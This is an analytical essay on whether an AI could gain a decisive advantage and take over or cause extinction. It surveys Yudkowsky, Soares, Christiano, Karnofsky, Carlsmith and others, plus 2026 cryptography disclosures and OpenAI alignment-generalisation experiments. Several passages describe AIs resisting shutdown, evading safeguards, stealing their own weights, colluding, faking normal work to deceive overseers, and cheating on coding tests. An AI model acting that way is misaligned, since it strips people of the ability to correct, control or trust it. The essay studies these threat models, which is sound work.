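Christiano's hope has another problem that doesn't depend on speed. Aligned AIs would often lack permission to use the opportunities they found. A government is unlikely to let an AI rewrite the software that controls its nuclear weapons, and a company can't legally break into other people's computers to repair them. A rogue AI wouldn't ask for permission, and it could choose whichever attack was hardest to defend against, while the defenders would have to prepare for all of them. Aligned AIs are therefore most likely to use up the free energy that someone can profit from, and least likely to use up the kind that requires many governments to agree.

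### Reasons to expect many powers

A leading AI would have to turn its lead into control before its rivals caught up. The fastest way would probably be to attack the other labs' computers, by deleting their models or hiding small errors in their training code. But those labs would have AIs nearly as good as the attacker and strong reasons to expect an attack. Slower methods would take too long in a close race. A system with a few months' lead couldn't wait for an election and would struggle to earn enough money to buy up the chips its competitors needed.

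The leader might also face diminishing returns. According to scaling laws measured for language models, each further improvement of the same size in predicting text takes a much larger multiple of the resources. Suppose ability rises by one point each time resources double. A lab with twice its rival's resources would be one point ahead, and would stay only one point ahead if both labs' resources grew a thousandfold. New chips and power plants also take months or years to build, even if an AI designs them in an afternoon. Training a leading model from scratch takes months too, so a three-month lead may be too short to produce even one successor that way.

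These limits would make a runaway lead less likely, but they come from today's methods. An AI that could learn while in use, without a long training run, would avoid one of them. Growth could also favor whichever system started first. Large human organizations slow down partly because their members pursue their own interests. An organization made of copies of one AI might not have that problem and so might keep growing.

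Rivals could also join forces. If strengths simply add up, a leader that is A times as strong as each of n equal rivals can hold them all off only if

A > n

With a lead of 1.7, two rivals are enough to stop the leader, but with a lead of 90, it would take more than 90. In strategy games, players attack whoever is about to win, but they can all see the leader's position and talk to each other at once. A real leader might hide its strength until it was too late to form an alliance. Kokotajlo also expected alliances to be harder in AI research than in trade, because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that an alliance that pooled its research would itself be a single project and could get a decisive advantage.

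States may be the most important members of such an alliance. Bostrom expected that if large powers foresaw an intelligence explosion, they would monitor the leading projects or take them over, though he thought a small, secret project would be hard to find. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano's argument seems more convincing for a company that needs an enormous data center than for the small group Byrnes imagines, with a few chips and a new algorithm.

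However, security measures that stop a rogue AI from breaking into other labs would also stop an aligned AI from breaking into a lab to disable a rogue one. Dangerous systems may therefore survive in a world where nobody can get a decisive advantage.

### A hard call

Yudkowsky and Soares seem less committed to the idea of a single dominant AI than their critics sometimes suppose. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of a takeover by one AI, called Sable. In an online supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they say they chose one AI because they think it is realistic and because it was easier to write, since a story with many AIs would be full of distracting politics between factions.

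Proponents of the idea that one system could outrun every rival point to AlphaGo and ChatGPT, which were each basically alone in their class when they came out, even though competitors had similar systems. They compare this to the threshold for a nuclear chain reaction. But neither lead was decisive, because AlphaGo could only play Go and ChatGPT's competitors caught up. For the comparison to hold, the first system past the threshold would have to gain enough power to stop the others from crossing it.

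According to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require such a threshold. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, quotes other online material in which they call it "a hard call" whether one AI will dominate. The book also mentions an alternative story, in which thousands of superhuman AIs around the world wait until a change of strategy would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose either way. So evidence that the labs are close together weakens the case for the singlehanded threat Soares described in 2022, but hardly weakens the case for their general warning.

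### When are many copies one system?

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI might together be able to do more than all of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people control them. The developer might sell versions adapted to each customer's goals, which would spread the power among many users.

The copies would amount to one system only if they had the same goal and could coordinate, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee either. If training gives a model the goal of winning its user's approval, two copies that work for competing companies have opposing aims. If the goal is instead a particular state of the world, such as one in which as many computers as possible work on a certain problem, any copy's success helps all the others. Both kinds of model might do their daily work equally well,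 so a developer could find it hard to tell which kind it had built.

If copies did share an aim, they would make an unusually loyal organization. A dictator has to worry that the generals will rebel, and Bostrom thought AI might solve this problem. Such loyalty is one reason to think a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage if it got one. Byrnes adds that copies could communicate much faster than people.

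Identical copies also share their blind spots, which could slow their research. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that scientific breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently. For decades, most doctors thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right. A thousand copies of one model might all have accepted the study. This is a reason to expect the rest of the world, with its many different models, to discover things the leader misses. But the leading lab could also train several different models and have them work together, so its advantage in computing power might matter more than the variety among its rivals' models.

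AIs from different developers might cooperate against people too. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make deals with one another, and in the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo imagines powerful AIs launching a joint coup once they judge that the time has come. Such a plot would be riskier for them than one among copies. Suppose it involves n AIs, and each independently has a probability p of warning people. Then

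probability that none of them warns anyone = (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 AIs independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, the plot has only about a 36% chance of staying secret. Twenty copies of the same model in the same situation would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of their plot staying secret might be close to 95%. For AIs from different companies, the chance would fall somewhere in between, since they have learned from much of the same text. People who want AIs to watch one another should therefore use models trained as differently as possible.

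## Could scientific mastery be turned into power over the physical world?

Physicists worked out in early 1939 that splitting uranium atoms releases energy, but the first atomic bomb took another six years and the work of more than 100,000 people. An AI that mastered physics or bioengineering would likewise have to get from knowing how something works to building it, and then overcome people who tried to stop it.

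How hard it would be to turn scientific mastery into physical power depends on the outcome. A system might do severe damage, for example by disabling a country's electricity supply, even if people switched it off the next day. To take over, it would need lasting control over everyone who could stop it. To cause extinction, it would have to kill even the people in the most remote places. Soares wrote of a threat to "the entire world", which covers both takeover and extinction.

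### Routes from knowledge to power

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, summarizes how Bostrom thought a superintelligence could defeat humanity. It could hack computers across the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, and develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to overpower armies. These routes differ mainly in how much they require someone to build.

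Someone attacking computer systems has to build almost nothing, because the machines are already running. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a letter the next month, technology companies predicted that AI-driven attacks would become more frequent and more complicated, but said that AI also gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But an attacker who breaks into a computer gains only what that computer controls, and its owners can often disconnect it or restore it from a backup.

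A system could get people to do physical work for it by persuading or paying them. An AI that can do the work of a remote employee could earn wages, trade on markets, and pay contractors who don't know who employs them. Advances in biology are attractive to an attacker because living things copy themselves, so a small amount of laboratory work could have very large effects.

Advanced manufacturing is the most demanding route, but it would give a system the most power, because a system with its own factories might not need people. It might gain some of that independence by using robots that people had already built. RAND, an American research organization, says millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

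### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares combine several of these routes in their 2025 book's story about an AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the plot. Sable gets around its safeguards, secretly steals its own weights, and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic self-copying factories, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

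AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, quotes details from the book. Galvanic, the company that develops Sable, runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, during which it has over a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis during this run but chooses not to, because a proof would attract attention. Later it builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine and is too limited in other ways to disobey.

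The early steps in this story require great skill but no new science. A system that steals its own weights needs to be good at breaking into computers, which today's models already are. Creating the pandemic requires skill in biology at or beyond the level of the best experts, and access to laboratories. Only the microscopic factories require science far beyond anything people have, and the power plants and probes come after them. Without the factories, Sable might still kill a huge number of people and gain a lot of control, but it would depend on human industry.

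Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable overcomes is a place where people could make takeover harder. Better security could protect the weights and the laboratories, and cheap language models could check everything a more powerful model writes for signs of malice. He also finds it implausible that intelligence agencies would blame Sable's attacks on human hackers, or that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

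The events of 2026 partly support him. People traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's models, although OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the proof became public, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would have heard about a proof that a model had not disclosed. Governments might also struggle to identify an attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify the attacker, because the international response depended on it.

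### Many copies instead of one genius

Karnofsky doesn't think an AI would need superhuman science to defeat humanity. He considers a system that can do about what a person can do from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so

copies that could run for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

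Suppose training an AI system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year with the computing power it used for training. Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million, which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and could research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

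Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way around people switching off their data centers, although he accepts that shutdowns would make things harder for them. The AIs might recruit human allies through promises, deception or blackmail, and have those allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. They might also fake the signs of normal work, so that a company believed its AIs were earning it money while they were working for themselves. A fairly small amount of property safe from shutdown could house a very large number of AIs.

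Karnofsky's estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If one copy uses 10¹⁶ operations per second, perhaps because it reasons at length about every step, the same hardware supports only about three million copies. The argument also depends on the copies cooperating against people. He deliberately leaves their motives aside, and other AIs might resist them.

Still, the argument weakens the link between scientific mastery and danger, because three million tireless experts with a common aim would be a formidable organization even if none of them could invent anything that a good human scientist couldn't. But most of them couldn't do laboratory or factory work until someone gave them a way to handle physical objects, and the number of laboratories is limited.

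### Waiting for experiments

Many people who doubt that an AI could quickly develop new technology argue that physical experiments are slower than thinking. Cells take time to grow, and nobody can learn how a new material ages without letting it age or finding a reliable way to speed up the process.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope treats new data as the limit on an AI's progress beyond human knowledge. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes objects to the idea that we could measure this progress by counting the AI's experiments and training runs. He compares evidence from experiments to fuel, and judgment to the engine and steering wheel. A scientist needs judgment to decide which evidence would be useful, how to collect it and what it means. Often the data are already in published papers but nobody has analyzed them well, which Byrnes says happens all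 the time in his neuroscience work.

A simple model shows what each of them gets right. If a project takes N rounds of experiments, one after another, then

total time = N × (time for thinking + time in the laboratory)

Suppose a human team needs 40 rounds, with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of laboratory work in each. The project takes 160 weeks, or about three years. An AI that thinks instantly but needs the same experiments would take 80 weeks. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only ten rounds, it would take 20 weeks. Judgment therefore helps more than speed in this example, as Byrnes would expect. But the AI still has to wait for the laboratory in every round, because better judgment doesn't speed up processes such as cell division.

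Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to address every part of this formula. Kraus reports that they think it would replace some experiments with computer simulations and learn as much as possible from existing observations. In their view, it would also design technology with large safety margins, so that its designs would work even if some questions remained open, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools. Kraus grants that these methods could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

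AlphaFold provides some evidence for both sides. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Its better method got far more out of those data than people had, and its predictions now save biologists many experiments. But laboratories had spent about five decades collecting the structures, and AlphaFold could not have learned without them. So an AI should advance fastest in fields with a lot of good data that people haven't fully used, and much more slowly where nobody has made the measurements. Pope's limit is therefore serious for entirely new technology, such as self-replicating factories, for which there are no data.

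### Ability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more generally that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" mixes up capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They think people and organizations will mostly stay in control even when AI is very advanced, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the difference between inventing something and getting it used. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A new model is an invention. Someone then has to turn it into a product, such as a code editor, and people have to adopt the product and adapt their work to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis that there is "a long causal chain" between improvements in AI and effects on society. Benefits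 and risks come when people deploy a system, so society can act at many points along the way.

This account explains well why a model that could improve hospitals might take years to do so. It is less convincing for a system that steals access, because such a system doesn't have to wait for a hospital to approve a purchase. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reads the account's description of how people and AI would divide up work as not applying to superintelligent AI, an idea the account treats as incoherent as people usually conceive it. Soares's forecast is about something close to that kind of AI.

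### The cryptography findings

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, is a good test of how fast an AI could turn a discovery into power. Someone who finds a practical way to break a code needs no laboratory or factory, only a computer and the encrypted messages, so the delay between making the discovery and using it should be about as short as it gets.

The first notable results came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the two results required very different checks. Anyone could run the HAWK attack code and see that it worked,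 because it broke a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. For a subtle speed-up like the one for AES, a computer can check a proof, but human experts often have to make sure that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one. The main result was a new quantum attack on lattices with an algebraic structure that two American standards use.

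A group of outside cryptographers had two weeks to study the results before publication. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), they concluded that the attack requires vastly more computation against those standards than the best attacks people already knew, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short. The attack matters because of how its cost grows. It rises roughly as

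cost = n^(c × log n)

where n measures the size of each structured component, and c depends on how many components there are. Suppose, for illustration, that an older attack costs 2ⁿ, that c is 20, and that the logarithm is to base 2. At n = 256, the size that the standards use, the older attack costs 2²⁵⁶ and the new one costs 2¹²⁸⁰, which is far worse. At n = 65,536, the older attack costs 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ and the new one only 2⁵¹²⁰. The new attack would therefore be a huge improvement against a code that nobody uses. The group expected others to improve it soon, but still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes designed to resist quantum computers. It advised users to choose the highest level of security they could support and to design systems so that they could replace one scheme with another quickly.

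A more serious discovery became public two days later, on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the findings didn't present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum codes. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, says such a warning is quite rare.

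On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and tightened security around their most capable models. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum codes from several years away to the first half of 2027.

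Outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it was new and valid. Whitehouse refused to name the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the American standards agency had disclosed almost nothing and that academic cryptographers had largely stayed silent. As he understands it, those who know the details have sworn secrecy. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms.

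The lattice attack did no immediate harm because it costs too much and requires a machine that doesn't exist. With so little information, it is harder to say why the secret findings did no immediate harm, but several things probably helped. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit them, which suggests that an attack takes a state's resources. Replacement codes already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Most importantly, the people who found the weaknesses reported them instead of using them.

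So the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor only in part. Knowing about the weaknesses didn't give anyone power by itself, and institutions responded within days of the announcement. But that response depended on the discoverers' choice to disclose. If a misaligned AI had found the same weaknesses and hidden them, nobody would have had this reason to hurry. The AI would still have needed to obtain the right messages, and perhaps a great deal of computing power, before it could gain anything.

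Replacing the old codes will also take years. Britain still asks organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and an American order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, so a discovery made now could expose secrets sent years ago. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so a single AI might not remain the only one with such a discovery for long.

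### What extinction would require

An AI that could read secret messages would still be far from able to kill everyone. In 2025, researchers at RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

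They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But they thought an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by secretly organizing the production of enough of certain greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide.

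Disease was also a plausible threat, but survivors would be the main difficulty for the AI. If a disease kills a fraction d of everyone alive, then

survivors = population × (1 − d)

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population below 4,000, the disease would have to leave fewer than one person in two million alive, even though many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

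The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants, and persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without human support after society began to collapse, because causing extinction would require further action. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident. He doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the dangerous gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study judged that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present,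 but could cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and authority.

The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with specific obstacles. But its scenarios start from known dangers, so it can't rule out the kind of new technology that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The team also deliberately ignored outcomes short of extinction, which include most of the ways an AI could ruin or rule the world.

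| Outcome | What the system has to do | Must it manage without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | Succeed once against something vital | No, it can fail soon afterward |
| Takeover | Keep control over everyone who could stop it | No, people can go on working for it |
| Extinction | Reach every isolated group of survivors | Yes, at least until the last of them die |

### Could an AI survive without people?

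An AI runs on chips that need electricity and cooling. People operate the power stations, repair the cables, deliver the fuel and make the replacement parts. Chip factories depend on machines, chemicals and specialists from many countries. A system that killed most people before it could do without them would probably soon lose its power supply.

New chips might be a less urgent problem than they seem. Suppose a tenth of the world's AI chips fail each year and nobody makes any more. The share still working after t years is

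0.9^t

After ten years, about 35% would still work. If the AI needed only one chip in a thousand, the stock would last about 65 years. But without people, robots would have to find and install the working chips and keep the power on, which would require them to do a very wide range of repairs. The robots would wear out too, so the system would eventually need an industry that could reproduce itself.

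Such an industry wouldn't have to support today's population or make today's range of goods. Karnofsky imagines AIs starting from a protected headquarters, possibly underground, and using their income to buy more computing power and build more factories. But an AI that expands this way buys from human suppliers, so it needs the rest of the economy to keep working until its own industry can replace it.

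In the book, Sable's microscopic factories solve this problem. Without such factories, an AI that cared about its own future would have good reason to keep people alive and working, at least for a while. That offers some protection against extinction but much less against takeover, because captive workers could still run a power station. Karnofsky counts it as a defeat if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

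## Would safety training hold, and could people correct a failure in time?

To threaten the world, an AI would need a motive as well as the ability, and people would have to fail to notice and correct that motive. An AI that could take control of the world's power stations would do no harm if it never tried to, just as surgeons know how to kill their patients but almost none of them want to.

Even a perfectly obedient AI could threaten the world, because it would give its power to whoever gave the orders. Yudkowsky has discussed plans in which a lab uses overwhelming power for one limited purpose, such as restricting who can have powerful computers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

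### Why Soares expects good behavior to break down

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept being shut down. It teaches them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they will keep their impact low. It also finds that they answer moral questions well. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. Its habits of accurate thinking carry over to new fields, but its willingness to be shut down doesn't.

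He explains this by saying that good methods of thinking leave a system's goals open, as a "free parameter". This is Yudkowsky's point that experience can correct a system's false beliefs but not its goals. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge will hold finds out when it falls, but a system with the wrong goals can get exactly the results it predicted.

Training a system to accept shutdown has a further problem, which is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Suppose training gives a system an aversion of strength c to resisting shutdown, and that staying on is worth V to it. It resists if

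increase in its chance of staying on × V > c

Suppose an AI system values achieving its goal at V = 1,000 and would lose c = 10 by resisting. A weak system that could improve its chances by only 0.1 percentage points complies, because its expected gain of 1 is less than 10. A system that could improve them by 50 points resists, because its expected gain is 500. Both have the same motives, so a developer who tested only the weak one would have seen only obedience.

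The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural network training favors simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned". The post argues that an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want isn't the main problem. Soares gives little weight to an AI's good answers to moral questions for a similar reason. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive.

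### Did humans betray evolution?

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, including hunger and sexual desire. People now understand genetic fitness, but they haven't adopted it as their goal, and they use condoms to have sex without reproducing. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone wants to replace the enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

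Others, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, see the same history as a success. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* summarizes their case. Humans haven't gone extinct, and most people still want children, even though birth rates in most countries are well below the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep the population steady. Our descendants may also settle the universe, which would be a triumph in evolutionary terms. Byrnes answers that if people really cared about genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

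Byrnes doesn't think anyone can settle whether evolution should be pleased with modern humans. Ev, the imaginary designer in his story, could have chosen the same design for several different reasons. If people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular. Byrnes claims only that modern humans would surprise her. That conclusion is weaker than Soares's, but it is still worrying for a developer who couldn't try again after a surprise.

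Pope rejects the comparison altogether because every brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore the products of different training runs, and we can learn little from them about how one trained system will behave when its circumstances change. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy, because developers shape their systems on purpose. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely stay friendly across the current range of human behavior, though the process might fail at abilities far beyond ours.

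Natural selection also couldn't have given early humans a direct desire for genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn what honesty and helpfulness mean before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful. Human history therefore shows that drives can stop serving their original purpose, but it is poor evidence about how often this will happen in a system that already understands what its developers want.

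### The case that alignment generalizes further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite of Soares's view, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. In training, a "reward model" often scores the main model's outputs, and it can be as small as a single layer added to a large network. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad and lose little, but an AI that is unsure how to build something has no similarly easy fallback.

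Byrnes gives the example that he is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. By the same argument, an AI that had learned people's preferences would have a view on technologies that nobody has invented.

Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better ways to spread training across many chips, and doesn't expect any of the 88 pairs to conflict catastrophically. For example, a new network design might require engineers to retune a technique that trains models on human ratings, but it wouldn't make the technique useless. Pope makes an exception for tools that inspect a model's internal workings, since these depend on the details of the design. He is also more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data and the long-term effects are hard to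 predict.

Millidge makes a good case that a capable AI will understand what people want. Soares would agree, but the dispute is about whether the AI will care. Christiano is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but he too thinks that an accurate model of the world is a more robust thing for an AI to learn than a habit of "generally being nice". Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in an agent, and that a powerful system could find weaknesses in a reward model if it optimized against it directly. Pope's list is also limited, because all eleven advances are things that human researchers did to neural networks, and none resembles an AI that starts to work out new sciences for itself.

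### How much the AI learns alone

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that the answer depends on how much the AI learns without supervision. If people work alongside it at every step, they can tell it what they think of each new option as it comes up, and in his view the optimists are then mostly right. But an AI that spends months generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them by itself will change its own situation, so it will face choices and use concepts that nobody had in mind during its training. Byrnes doubts that a motive to obey would reliably survive this, though he doesn't think failure is inevitable.

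Developers could avoid the problem by keeping people involved, but customers will want AIs that don't need people involved. Byrnes points out that an AI in charge of a company must be able to keep figuring out new things that its makers couldn't predict.

A commenter on his review replied that language models get a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev gave her humans, including millions of personal stories and the reasoning of judges. The commenter added that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes answered that the change he worries about hasn't happened yet, so the good behavior of today's models can't show how later models will behave after it. He may be right, but then his prediction, like Soares's, will be very hard to test before the change happens.

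### Do an AI's motives have to be exactly right?

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would leave no room for people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic when he published his critique, accepts much of this. He grants that an AI's motives may be alien, and that an AI that reshaped the whole future according to slightly wrong values would produce a world of almost no value. But he thinks developers can aim for the less demanding goal of an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power.

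Developers could influence every term in the shutdown inequality. They could lower V by giving many AIs only short-term tasks, since power takes time to become useful. They could raise c by training AIs to refuse certain kinds of action whatever the consequences. They could also restrict what an AI can reach, so that resistance would rarely succeed. Carlsmith's own account also includes how averse the AI is to a failed attempt and how satisfied it would be with the best peaceful alternative. In his view, the book assumes that a takeover has almost no downside for the AI, so that even the slightest desire for power would be enough to motivate one. That may be true of a vast superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for the moderately superhuman systems that would come first, which he hopes could help with alignment research.

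Small errors in what an AI refuses to do may also be less dangerous than small errors in its goals. Suppose one AI values honesty, and another values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if one of those cases is an opportunity to take over. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. A program can reliably recognize cats in new photographs even if its concept of a cat is a bit strange. That would matter much more if someone asked it to create the most catlike image possible, because it would then search for the cases where its concept and ours differ.

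Carlsmith admits that an AI with a long-term goal might search in this way for a route to power that its rules don't cover. If training has a 99% chance of covering each route, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of covering all the routes when there are five, but only a 13% chance when there are 200. Making the aversion extremely strong wouldn't cover the missed routes, and might leave the AI too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs smarter than people to turn down power.

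He also complains that pessimists count an AI's bad behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behavior as evidence that it is easy.

### Testing trained behavior in new situations

The most encouraging experiment comes from OpenAI. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behavior spreads too. They wrote realistic conversations, set in twelve fields, to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained one model with 5% of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and the rest on OpenAI's usual mix, and a second model with the same computing power on the usual mix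 alone.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on only three. In a stricter version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health, but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. One of those tests used programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%, which still leaves a lot of cheating. The gains disappeared when the team used the full set of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, so the improvement came from what the team rewarded.

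The good behavior was also harder to undo. When the team prompted the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specially trained model's fell by 0.12. The team then trained models to give harmful medical advice. On a test of general misalignment, the specially trained model's score fell by 0.08, while the score of a model from before any reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this second comparison is weaker, because any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's behavior harder to change.

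Another OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had disappointing results. It compared three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One read 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another read the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third read neither. All three then practiced mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In ordinary chats, the two that had read about AI behavior scored about the same on most tests. When the copies worked as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

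The two experiments suggest that good behavior spreads further when developers reward a model for it than when the model only reads about it. This resembles the findings on ability, where practice brought out much ability that reading had left unused. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to be a fair test of reading against practice, and OpenAI tried only one kind of document.

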